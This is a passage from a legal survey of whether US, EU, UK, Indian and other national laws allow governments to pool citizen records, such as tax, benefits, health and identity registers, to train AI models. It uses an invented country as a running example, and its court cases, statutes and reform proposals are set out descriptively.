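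The suspension lasts until the appeal ends and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request for review. The majority's reading of section 1373 is therefore a prediction about the outcome. Lower courts will still give it weight, because the Supreme Court said in 2025 that its interim orders should inform how judges handle similar cases.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Section 1373 covers only information about citizenship and immigration status that is sent to or from DHS. If the invented country had the same law, its immigration ministry could use it to ask the tax office whether someone was a citizen, but not what that person earned. The benefits agency could not use it to get diagnoses from the health service. Almost none of the data used to train a population model is about citizenship.

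Within that field, though, the section covers a great many people, because "any individual" includes people born in the country. The expanded SAVE also shares birth dates, death indicators and full Social Security numbers along with the citizenship code, and the stay allows the whole exchange to continue. Because Social Security numbers can identify the same person in different databases, a ruling about citizenship data also makes later linkage easier. The same reasoning could apply to any other statute in which Congress ordered an exchange of data "notwithstanding" other laws.

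The government is moving from lookups to standing lists. Executive Order 14399, as described in the D.C. Circuit's *DSCC v. Trump* (2026), calls for a "State Citizenship List" for every state, compiled from several federal databases and naming the adult citizens who live there. The challengers had to show that they faced a concrete injury and that their case did not depend on events that might never happen. The Supreme Court examined both points for each challenged provision. According to *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* (Lucas, 2026), its 24 August decision cleared the way for DHS to build the lists. States don't have to use the lists.

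### The personnel records case

A judge in New York reached the opposite result from the Supreme Court, in a case about records to which section 1373 has little relevance. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps files on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, and in January 2025 it began opening them to DOGE staff. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's limits on disclosing records between agencies and its requirement to keep them secure and confidential. The government had said it was modernising its technology, but Cote found no evidence that this was why OPM gave about 20 people such sweeping access so quickly.

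Her ruling supports Frazier's view that giving DOGE staff access counts as disclosure. It also carries more legal weight than a ruling on interim relief, because she decided the question on the full evidence. However, Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that by the time of the ruling, many of the DOGE staff had left the government and OPM had already withdrawn their access. Cote postponed deciding on a remedy. Trujillo's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants OPM to at least fix the security problems that the access created.

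### Tax, Medicaid, food aid and voter rolls

In most of the other disputes, the government wanted the data to find immigrants, and the results have depended largely on which statute protects the records. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ICE requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 that August. In November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington blocked the arrangement because it probably violated section 6103 of the tax code. In February 2026, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to block it in a separate lawsuit.

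In June 2025 the federal health department gave DHS the records of Medicaid patients in several states. That August Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, barred DHS from using data from the states that had sued, because the government had reversed its policy without a reasoned decision. By December the government had written a policy to justify the sharing. Starting in January 2026, he let ICE have basic details such as addresses and birth dates, which he thought immigration law clearly allowed. He kept the block on medical information and on the records of citizens and lawful permanent residents. An agency that loses because it gave poor reasons can often try again with better ones, as this case illustrates.

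The food-aid dispute began when the agriculture department asked states for the names, Social Security numbers and addresses of everyone who had received food stamps since 2020, and threatened to withhold money from states that refused. In October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney, also in San Francisco, blocked the threat for the states that had sued. The food-aid statute limits who may receive such records from states and how they may use them. Her order could not help people in the many states that had handed over their data willingly.

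The Justice Department also demanded complete voter rolls from the states and sued those that refused. In January 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit against that state, *United States v. Weber*. Five months later, Sooknanan drew on his opinion in saying that Congress had wanted to prevent "formal or de facto national data banks".

### Who can sue, and when

Federal courts hear lawsuits only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied it in a case against a credit agency that had wrongly labelled thousands of people as possible terrorists. About 1,800 of them could sue because the agency had sent the label to businesses, but some 6,000 others could not, because the label had stayed in its files.

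Judges disagree about how this applies to government records. A Fourth Circuit panel held in 2025 that people probably had no standing to challenge DOGE's access to their data when nobody had shown that anyone had looked at their particular entries. The full court rejected that view in 2026, holding that disclosing Social Security data resembles an old privacy tort, intrusion upon seclusion, even if the victims are unaware of it. Sooknanan agreed with the full court's view. The Supreme Court's SAVE majority relied on a narrower injury, that of a naturalised voter in Louisiana whose Social Security file still listed her as a foreigner and who would probably have to prove her citizenship.

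If later courts require an injury of that kind, people whose records go into a training set will find it hard to sue. They would receive no letter and lose no registration, and they might never learn that their records were used. Someone whom the model flagged for investigation could point to a harm, but only after the training was over. The Fourth Circuit's view would allow a lawsuit as soon as one agency unlawfully gave the records to another.

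The courts have also moved more slowly than the agencies. The expanded SAVE ran for 13 months before Sooknanan set it aside, and her judgment was in force for 95 days. Cote ruled 21 months after OPM began giving DOGE access. An agency could train a model in much less time than that.

A judgment may also come too late to retrieve the data. Chhabria's first Medicaid order dealt with this by barring DHS from using records it already held, which a court can do without knowing where every copy is. The SSA's trouble with the outside server shows how hard it would have been to carry out a deletion order. Whether a deletion order could also cover a model trained on the records is a separate legal question.

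### Proposals for reform, and the case for more sharing

Some members of Congress have begun trying to strengthen the Privacy Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the public in 2025 how to update it and published a report in February 2026. Four Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden, introduced a Privacy Act Modernization Act in 2025 that would limit how agencies may disclose data and make it easier to sue them.

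Stronger remedies would help most in cases like the one against OPM, where a judge has found a violation but the access has already ended. They would not have changed the SAVE ruling, because the majority thought the agencies had probably broken no law. Congress could address that ruling by specifying that section 1373 does not override the Privacy Act, since the majority relied on what Congress meant in 1996. It could also extend the 1988 matching rules beyond federal benefits and payroll. Agencies that combined databases for other reasons, including to train a model, would then need a written agreement with an end date.

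Supporters of more data sharing argue that the barriers cost money and let errors persist. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put improper payments at about $162 billion in fiscal year 2024, though it does not attribute all of them to poor access to data. The administration told the Supreme Court that blocking SAVE made ineligible voters harder to detect. Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project, which campaigns for stricter voting rules, told Lucas that the federal government does not want to be complicit in fraud by sending mail-in ballots to noncitizens.

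The best evidence for sharing comes from a narrow exchange. Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to the SSA's full file of deaths from December 2023, and the Treasury reported that in the first five months it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in payments. The statute covers one file, one recipient and one purpose, and officials did not need to merge any registers. Congress could also authorise agencies to combine records for a general training set, but its members would have to vote for it openly.

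## What do European data protection rules forbid?

European data protection law covers every use of personal records, including uses inside a single office, whereas the American Privacy Act applies mainly when records leave an agency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers all "processing" of personal data. This includes storing, consulting, combining and disclosing records, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Training a model on records is also processing. If the invented country belonged to the EU and put benefits and health in one ministry, that ministry would still need a legal basis both for merging their registers and for the training.

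### Why public bodies need a task laid down in law

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and public bodies can use few of them. Consent rarely works, because people are not free to refuse an authority that decides their taxes or benefits. Companies that train AI models usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets three conditions for this basis in *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

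A public authority cannot rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for processing personal data in its official tasks. Under the GDPR's preamble, the legislature must decide that basis. A summary of the EDPB's 2024 draft in the National Law Review mentions rare exceptions, but a model that helps run the benefits system would hardly be one, since running benefits is the agency's official task.

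Public bodies therefore depend on two other legal bases. One covers processing that a legal obligation requires. The other covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority, and *Public Interest and Official Authority (Article 6(1)(e) GDPR)* calls it the most important basis in the public sector. Both must rest on EU or national law. A single law can cover several kinds of processing and need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how officials will apply it.

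Lawyers can argue about how much a general statute covers. The invented country's benefits agency would say that the law tells it to pay the right people and that a fraud model is a way to do that. An opponent would reply that the processing must be "necessary". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that processing must stay within what is strictly necessary. *Legal Bases for Processing (Article 6 GDPR)* concludes that data being useful is therefore not enough. The agency must also limit the data to what the purpose requires, which the American need-to-know exception does not clearly demand. It would have to explain why it needs every claimant's file when a sample might do.

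Health data has further protection. Article 9 of the GDPR bans its use unless an exception applies, and most of the exceptions a government could use require a specific law with safeguards. A general duty to run hospitals well would probably not allow the health service to send every patient's diagnoses to a training cluster.

### When officials want to reuse old records

Article 5 contains the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, and Article 6(4) lists what a body must consider before deciding that a new purpose is compatible with the original one:

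- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, and whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

A fraud model trained on the agency's own past claims has a good chance of passing this test. A population model built from tax returns has little chance, because its link to assessing tax is weak, taxpayers had to file, and the consequences depend on uses nobody has chosen yet. Replacing names with codes would help, but it is only one consideration. The test resembles the "meaningful degree of convergence" that the judge required in the SAVE case, except that European officials must also consider how the new use would affect people.

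A legislature can authorise a new use of records even if it is incompatible with the original purpose, provided the law is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting one of the aims in Article 23. Those aims include national security, crime prevention, taxation, public health and social security, so most plans for pooling records could cite at least one. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to a Swedish builder's staff register, which had been kept for tax inspections and which the other side in a private lawsuit wanted as evidence. The court accepted that national law could permit this use, but required the judge to weigh the workers' interests and limit what the parties saw.

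Article 23 also lets legislatures restrict people's rights to be told about processing, to see their data, to have it corrected or erased, and to object. Any restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the law must specify the purposes, the kinds of data, the bodies in charge, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. The processing still needs a legal basis. The GDPR restrains officials more firmly than parliaments, and a government with a majority can pass the law it needs, within the limits set by the courts.

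### What courts demand of the statute

The constitutional limits on such statutes go back to West Germany's planned 1983 census. The census law let municipalities use people's answers to correct their population registers and let officials pass some details to other authorities. After widespread protests, the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census. In its ruling on 15 December 1983, it accepted most of the questions but struck down the provisions that allowed the answers to be used for administration.

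The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stop exercising other rights, such as the right to protest. It also held that no personal data is trivial under automatic processing, because a harmless detail can become revealing when combined with others. A legislature that compels people to give information must therefore define the purpose precisely and for a particular field, and the state may not stockpile identifiable data for undefined purposes. This led to the idea that data should stay separated within the state, which German lawyers call the "informational separation of powers".

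The court made an exception for statistics, because nobody can list their later uses in advance, but only if the statisticians keep the data from the rest of the administration. West Germany held its census under a new law in 1987.

A general training set conflicts with this judgment more directly than with anything in the US Privacy Act. Such a set is valuable for uses its builders have not yet thought of, and the German court forbade the state to collect identifiable data for undetermined purposes. The judgment binds only German authorities, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires specified purposes and a basis laid down by law.

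The EU Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a transfer between two agencies in *Bara* (2015). Romania's tax authority had sent self-employed people's declared incomes to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. Nobody had told them about the transfer. The government relied on a statute requiring agencies to send the fund the data it needed to establish who was insured, and on a protocol between the two bodies. The court noted that income was not among the data needed for that, and that the protocol was neither legislation nor officially published. It held that EU law did not allow one public body to send personal data to another for processing without informing the people concerned.

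*Bara* arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The GDPR keeps the duty to inform people but waives it where a law expressly provides for the transfer and includes suitable protections. A government can therefore satisfy *Bara* by writing the exchange and those protections into a published statute. The ruling still prevents two agency heads from pooling records through an agreement that few people outside government will read, which is the quickest method. A statute can also fail in court. In 2020, a Dutch court found that a law on matching records to detect welfare fraud violated the right to private life.

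### The exception for research and statistics

The most promising legal route to a population model is to treat the project as research. Article 5 treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, so the project can skip the test in Article 6(4). Article 89 requires the researchers to use only the data they need, and to work without identifying people if the purpose allows it. Research on health data also requires a law that permits it. National law may restrict people's rights to see their data, correct it or object, if those rights would seriously impair the research. The researchers need not notify 60 million people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the notice.

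The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly enough to include technological development and demonstration. A health ministry could reasonably argue that training a model to test whether income histories predict illness is research. The argument gets weaker as the model comes closer to a product. According to the preamble, statistical results must not be used to support measures or decisions about a particular person. Article 89 relaxes people's rights only for the research part of processing that also serves another purpose.

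Under these rules, the invented country could lawfully train a model on pseudonymised records from all three registers and publish findings about groups, but its benefits agency would need its own legal basis to run the model on claimants. This is close to the American position on models trained through the Census Bureau. In both cases, it is uncertain whether the restrictions on the data also apply to the weights of a model trained on it.

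### What police may do with their own data

When competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, they follow the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead of the GDPR. Each member state has to turn the directive into national law. If police asked for tax records, the tax office would have to justify the disclosure under the GDPR, while the directive would govern what the police did with the records. Intelligence services are largely exempt from both laws, because national security lies outside EU law.

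The directive lets police use data collected for one investigation for another policing purpose, without a separate compatibility test, if a law authorises the use and it is necessary and proportionate. They may process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only where strictly necessary. Police need a law that allows them to use their data for anything other than policing, and the GDPR then normally applies.

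German courts have added stricter limits. Since 2017 police in Hesse had used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, to search several police databases together and find connections. Hamburg had passed a similar law but not yet used it. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found both states' provisions unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's immediately but left Hesse's in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 so that the state parliament could replace it.

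The court accepted that police may analyse data automatically, but objected that the two laws allowed this for almost any data and any method without a high enough threshold. Analysis can produce new knowledge about people, so it adds to the intrusion of the original collection, and the intrusion is greater when the pool includes witnesses and people who merely reported a crime. Where the intrusion is serious, police may analyse the data only if there is a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it narrows the data and the methods. The judges saw a particular risk in self-learning systems, which may develop patterns that officers cannot trace.

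State parliaments have since passed new powers, some of which cover developing software as well as using it. In January 2025 Hamburg amended its police data act to let police train and test learning IT systems on personal data they already held. This applies when they need unaltered data, or when removing identities is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Baden-Württemberg passed a comparable clause in November 2025, in the package that authorised automated analysis by its police.

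These clauses matter because they make training a purpose of its own, separate from any investigation. Their defenders can argue that software trained on artificial files makes more mistakes on real ones, and that nobody loses their liberty just because a program learned from their witness statement. The objections are that a threshold based on danger does not work for training, which happens before there is a suspect, and that the people in the files include victims. The 2023 judgment did not deal with training, but its reasoning suggests that breadth counts against a law, and "data the police already hold" is very broad. However, the clauses do not give the police records held by anyone else. Hamburg's clause let officers train software on their own case files but did not entitle them to the tax register.

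### Would the Digital Omnibus help governments?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. One clause would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. Member states at first opposed the clause, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. The idea returned in a compromise text of 21 May, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). On 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88 bis.

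Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The privacy group noyb counts Germany among the supporters in *AI* (2026), but Rudl's account is more specific and includes one of Germany's complaints, that the Commission had not assessed the effects beforehand. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

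Article 88 bis would give public bodies almost no direct help. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, it would allow the use of personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which Article 6 bars public authorities from using when performing their tasks. Unless the final text also removes that bar, a tax office will still need a law to train AI on personal data.

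The member states' version could even restrict governments slightly more than current law does. Today people can object to processing based on a public task but not to processing required by a legal obligation. According to Cornelißen, the new article would apply safeguards and the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If courts agree, people could object even when a statute orders an agency to train a model, though the agency could still override an objection by showing compelling grounds. noyb considers the reference to existing safeguards redundant, which would mean that nothing changes.

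Other parts of the package bear more on pooling:

- **Pseudonymised data.** A new Article 25a provides that such data is not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. A government could have a trusted body link the registers and give a separate research agency only coded records, which the agency would then claim are outside the GDPR. Cornelißen notes that anyone who processes data on another's behalf stays within the GDPR, so a contractor training a model for the ministry could not make this claim. Detailed life histories would also be hard to pass off as unidentifiable.
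- **Sensitive data.** AI developers could tolerate health details that end up in their training data by accident, but could not collect them on purpose. This is no use to a government that wants the health register.
- **Duty to inform.** The proposal relaxes this duty for some organisations. In a later draft, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes it, the relief did not extend to relations with public authorities.

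The Commission's original proposal also made explicit that further use of data for research is compatible with the purpose of collection, without the Article 6(4) test, and it defined research broadly. If the final text keeps these provisions, they would help states more than the AI clause would, because states already rely on the research rules.

A government with no authority to train a model on citizen records might also be able to buy one from a company. The teachers' union federation ETUCE warns in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that firms supplying software to schools could use pupils' data to develop AI. That fear is partly justified. A supplier that works on a school's instructions may not reuse the data for its own purposes. If it does, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. Article 88 bis would make that basis easier to claim, though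 the limits on reusing data for new purposes would remain.

### Britain's general sharing powers

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but Parliament has also given public bodies more ways to share data. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets listed public bodies exchange personal data for listed purposes, such as improving services to households, collecting debts owed to the state and combating fraud. Ministers can extend the lists by regulations. A body that receives data may generally use it only for the purpose for which it was shared, with exceptions that include preventing crime and protecting national security. Unlawfully passing the data on can be a crime. Any sharing under the Act must still comply with data protection law.

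The Act's research power comes closest to what a population model would need. It allows public bodies to release data to accredited researchers for research in the public interest, after an accredited body has removed identities. The power does not cover data held for health or adult social care, so the invented country's project team could use it to obtain tax and benefit records but would need separate authority for diagnoses.

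The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the purpose rule. It lists uses that officials may treat as automatically compatible with the original purpose, including detecting crime, assessing tax and meeting a legal obligation, and a minister can add to the list by regulations. It also defines scientific research to include commercial work. The Act created "recognised legitimate interests", which exempt an organisation from the usual balancing test. A company can rely on one when a public body asks for personal data and states that it needs the data for its lawful public task. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their own tasks, so it does more to help government obtain data held by companies than to help departments share data with each other.

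British officials therefore need less new legislation than their European counterparts to start a particular data exchange. They cannot simply declare a national training set, because each power is tied to a purpose. But the 2017 Act does not prevent ministers from adding purposes one at a time, through regulations that Parliament would vote on and could reject but not normally amend.

### The invented country's plan under the GDPR

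If the invented country is an EU member with no special legislation, its benefits agency can probably train a fraud model on its own claims. Under *Bara*, an agreement between the agency and the tax office is not enough to add everyone's income to the training data. Parliament could authorise that exchange with a law that names the two bodies, the data, the purpose and a deletion date. A court would then ask whether the state needs everyone's income data to catch the few people who commit fraud.

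The government would have to choose whether to build the three-register model for research or for administration. Research would let it start sooner, but it could not use the results on individuals. To let several ministries use the model on named people, it would need a statute that described those uses in advance, and a broader description would make the statute harder to defend in court. If the border agency asked for access a year later, that would be a new purpose, and the government would have to repeat the analysis.

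Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a law authorises it with safeguards or another exception applies. An agency cannot always avoid this rule by having an official sign off on the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The 340,000 taxpayers whom the linkage software matched with somebody else's medical history could also demand that the ministry correct its dataset, since accuracy is a basic principle of the GDPR.

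Europeans would find it easier to challenge the project than Americans do. Anyone who thinks an agency has misused their data can complain to the national regulator without proving a loss, and a campaign group can complain for them. The regulator can order the agency to stop processing the data or to erase it, although whether an erasure order covers a trained model depends partly on whether regulators think the model contains personal data. Fines are a weaker threat. The GDPR allows fines of €20 million or more for breaches of its basic principles, but each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, and Germany has largely exempted its authorities.

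## Do national ID laws limit what a common number can join together?

If every register in the invented country carried the same number for each person, officials could skip most of the matching work. Laws on national identity numbers could therefore be another barrier to training AI on citizen records if they limited which registers may carry the number or what officials may do with it. Most of these laws govern who must have a number and when officials may demand it, and few limit what a government may learn from records that already share one.

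### How the design of a number affects linkage

The simplest design is a central register that gives each person one number for use everywhere. If agencies record the number correctly, they can match a person's records by that number alone. India's 12-digit Aadhaar number ends in a check digit, so software can reject an entry with one mistyped digit. Most of the remaining errors occur when an agency attaches a valid number to the wrong person's file, and these are hard to notice because the numbers still match.

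Austria gives each resident a different number in each sector of government. The system uses a secret key to encrypt the person's number in the central register of residents, which produces a source number. Software combines the source number with a code for a sector, such as health or tax, and puts the result through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The tax office and a hospital therefore cannot calculate each other's number for the same resident. When the law allows an exchange, a central authority supplies the second number in an encrypted form that only the other sector can read.

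This design requires officials to ask before they link records, so a request can be refused and leaves a trace. But two agencies could still match people by name and birth date, and Statistics Austria links records across sectors for approved research. A government with a majority in parliament could also order the authority to supply the numbers for everyone.

Estonia gives every resident one personal code but keeps its databases separate. Agencies exchange data through X-Road, launched in 2001, and each runs its own security server. If a benefits official needs a claimant's address, the agency's server sends a signed, encrypted request directly to the population register's server, which checks that the agency has permission for that kind of data. Both servers log the exchange. The data doesn't pass through a central database, and Estonians can go online to see many of the queries made about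 them.

X-Road is better at exposing improper lookups than at preventing pooling. Because the registers share a code, an agency with permission to query several of them can join and keep the answers. Statistics Estonia used joined registers to produce most of the 2021 census. A ministry could assemble a training set in the same way if the register owners gave it access, although the logs would show this.

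### How Indian records came to carry Aadhaar

India set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) by executive decision in 2009, and the authority issued its first Aadhaar number the next year. According to IAPP's *The Indian Supreme Court's Aadhaar judgement*, the number was meant to eliminate duplicates and be easy to verify, mainly so that the state could direct benefits to the right people. Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016, after about a billion people had enrolled.

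The central register holds little about each person: a name, birth date, sex, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans, with an optional phone number and email address. The Act forbids UIDAI from collecting people's religion, caste, language, income or medical history. An Aadhaar number shows that someone lives in India but doesn't prove citizenship, which the American SAVE system tries to establish. To check an identity, an agency sends the number with a fingerprint or a one-time code and usually gets back a yes or no. UIDAI is not allowed to record why the agency asked.

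A common number makes it possible to pool records when other registers carry it. Indian officials call adding Aadhaar numbers to an existing list "seeding". Ministries seeded their lists of people who receive food rations, cooking-gas subsidies, pensions and rural jobs, mainly to find anyone claiming twice. In 2017 Parliament required taxpayers to quote Aadhaar on their returns and link it to their tax account number (PAN). The government also ordered banks and phone companies to collect Aadhaar numbers from their customers. The number could then connect a household's rations with its income and bank accounts.

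Seeding also excludes people, because worn fingerprints and failed scans have kept some from their benefits. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) class this exclusion as a data quality failure. A model trained on the linked lists would learn from incomplete records of these people.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2018

The retired judge K.S. Puttaswamy began the challenge to Aadhaar in 2012. In 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court first ruled on the broader question, holding that privacy is a fundamental right. To limit it, the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. According to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, a bench of five judges ruled on Aadhaar itself on 26 September 2018. Four of them upheld the Act with changes.

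Aggregation was among the challengers' main objections. The Supreme Court of India (2018) recorded their argument that concentrating sensitive information could affect every aspect of a person's professional, religious and social life. Justice Sikri, writing for the majority, answered that Aadhaar collected only "minimal data", according to The Wire's *Supreme Court upholds validity of Aadhaar*. He also accepted the government's explanation that UIDAI did not know the purpose of each check and that data stayed in separate silos that nobody was allowed to merge. He concluded that profiling someone from the central register would be very difficult.

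The judges then went through the uses one by one:

- **Welfare.** The state may require Aadhaar for benefits that it pays from the Consolidated Fund, the central government's main account, as BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar* explains.
- **Tax.** The link to the PAN survived, because Parliament had legislated for it and it served to catch people with several tax accounts.
- **Banks.** The duty to link accounts failed the proportionality test. The majority saw no good reason to treat every account holder as a possible money launderer.
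- **Phones.** The link to SIM cards failed because it rested on a ministry circular and no statute authorised it.
- **Companies.** The majority narrowed section 57 of the Act so that companies and individuals could no longer demand Aadhaar checks under a contract, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*.
- **Logs.** The majority cut the time for which UIDAI could keep records of checks from five years to six months.
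- **National security.** The Act had let a senior civil servant order disclosure of Aadhaar data in the interest of national security. The majority struck this down as written. A judicial officer, such as a sitting High Court judge, would have to approve disclosure, according to IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar*.

Justice Chandrachud dissented from the whole scheme, as SFLC.in's *Key Highlights of the Aadhaar Judgment* reports. He argued that once agencies have added the Aadhaar number to their databases, anyone with access to those databases can reconstruct a person's life from records that used to be separate. This describes the risk from AI training better than the majority's reasoning does, because a ministry that wanted to predict illness or fraud would have little use for the central register and would want the agency databases that include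 the number.

Opponents of pooling can still use the majority's reasoning. If Aadhaar is constitutional partly because the silos stay apart, a government that merged them would undermine its own defence. But the Aadhaar Act contains no general ban on merging them. It restricts what agencies may do with the number and identity details, and has much less effect on the records of income, rations and pensions kept alongside them.

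### What has changed since the judgment

Parliament reversed part of the ruling within a year. The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2019 repealed section 57 but let people choose to use Aadhaar when they open a bank account or buy a SIM card. In response to criticism of national security disclosures, it also required a more senior civil servant to approve them, without requiring a judge's approval. In 2021 Parliament let election officials ask voters for their Aadhaar number to check the electoral roll.

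The government has also widened access through rules. In 2020 it allowed public bodies to run voluntary Aadhaar checks for "good governance" and to prevent welfare money from being lost. In January 2025 it extended this to private organisations that offer services in the public interest, subject to government approval.

Each extension relies on people agreeing to an identity check. That agreement does not cover AI training, and the Aadhaar Act lets organisations use the identity details only for purposes they stated at the time. But each new use adds another register that carries the number.

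### How the 2023 Act treats benefits and research

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, India's first general privacy statute for digital records, normally requires consent, but section 7 lists "legitimate uses" that do not need it. Government bodies may process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has already consented to the state using their data for some benefit of this kind, or if the data is in a government register that the central government has designated for the purpose. Under the first condition, consent that someone gave for food rations can support a later check on a pension, which is looser than the GDPR's rule on reuse.

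Section 7 also covers any function that the state performs under Indian law. (Security bodies can escape the Act altogether if the government exempts them.)

In November 2025 the government issued rules to accompany the Act, which set standards for benefits work. Officials may use only the data that the task requires and may keep it only as long as they need it. They must protect it from breaches, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, and tell people whom to contact and how to exercise their rights.

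The Act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers follow similar standards set out in the rules. The GDPR does apply to research.

The Act also weakens remedies against the state. People cannot demand that a government body erase their data, and they can demand a correction only if the body uses the data to make decisions that affect them. Under the November 2025 timetable, the main duties and rights do not begin until May 2027. The Act also faces a constitutional challenge, which Darapaneni and colleagues cover.

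### Could India train a model on linked Aadhaar records?

The Aadhaar Act protects fingerprints and iris scans more firmly than any other part of the record. It classes them as core biometric information and permits their use only to issue numbers and check identities, so a police force could not train a general recognition system on them. UIDAI could still argue that training its own matching software is part of checking identities. Photographs have less protection because the Act's definition of core biometric information does not name them.

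Aadhaar numbers, names and addresses fall under the rule about stated purposes. A ministry that collected them to check ration claims would struggle to justify passing them to a training project. Officials could avoid much of this problem by using the number to join the lists, then deleting it along with the names and addresses. The joined file would contain only incomes, rations and pensions, which the Aadhaar Act does not treat as identity information.

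The 2023 Act and the separate secrecy rules for tax data would both apply to that file. A welfare ministry that wanted to train a fraud model could cite its benefits work or its statutory functions, and would have to show that it needed each kind of data. A ministry that wanted a population model could present it as research, since training involves no decision about anyone and so fits the research exemption. As under the GDPR, officials would need another justification to use the predictions on individuals, but by then the model would exist. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish seven states of information, from "collected" through "inferred" to "acted upon", and argue that classical data governance deals only with the first, which is fairly true of India's identity law.

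Nothing in Indian legislation plainly forbids a government to train AI on linked records, so a challenger would have a better argument under the constitution. They could argue that the research exemption is too vague to count as the law that the 2017 judgment requires, or that using everybody's records is disproportionate when a sample would be enough. The bank-account ruling supports the second argument, because the majority rejected a measure that burdened every customer to catch a few criminals.

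### Why judges stopped schemes in Jamaica and Kenya

Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 would have required all citizens and residents to register and provide biometric data, and made refusal a crime. Julian Robinson, an opposition politician, sued. On 12 April 2019 three judges unanimously declared the whole Act void. They held that compulsory registration under threat of prosecution violated the right to privacy, and that the government had not shown that this was justified in a free and democratic society. They also found that the Act treated citizens and foreigners unequally, because citizens would have needed the new identification to deal with public bodies while foreigners could use other documents. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent. Jamaica passed a new Act in 2021 that made registration voluntary.

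Kenya's judges mostly objected to the way the government introduced its scheme. In 2019 officials registered more than 35 million people for a single number, the Huduma Namba. Parliament had authorised the underlying database through a short clause in an omnibus bill, and Kenya did not yet have a data protection statute. On 30 January 2020 three High Court judges accepted the idea of a central database but struck out the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. They let the scheme continue only if the government first put an adequate regulatory framework in place.

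The government issued regulations and began to roll out cards that November. On 14 October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout because officials had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the Data Protection Act 2019 requires for high-risk processing. The government objected that it had collected the data before the Act came into force, but Ngaah held that the duty applied anyway. In December 2023 a judge suspended the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, for about two months in a case that raised the same omission.

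The Jamaican ruling was more severe because it struck down the whole statute, but it was also easier to satisfy. A legislature can meet the court's main objection by removing the penalty for refusal, even though the register may end up holding almost the same people. The Kenyan rulings left the database in place but slowed its use. They could matter more to an AI project, because an assessment has to describe what officials intend to do with the data, and training a model on it would usually be a new and high-risk use.

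### Germany's second use for the tax number

Germany long avoided a common number. In its 1983 census judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court warned against a uniform personal identifier that would let the state combine its records into a profile. The law that introduced a permanent tax number for every resident in 2007 limited it to tax purposes, with narrow exceptions.

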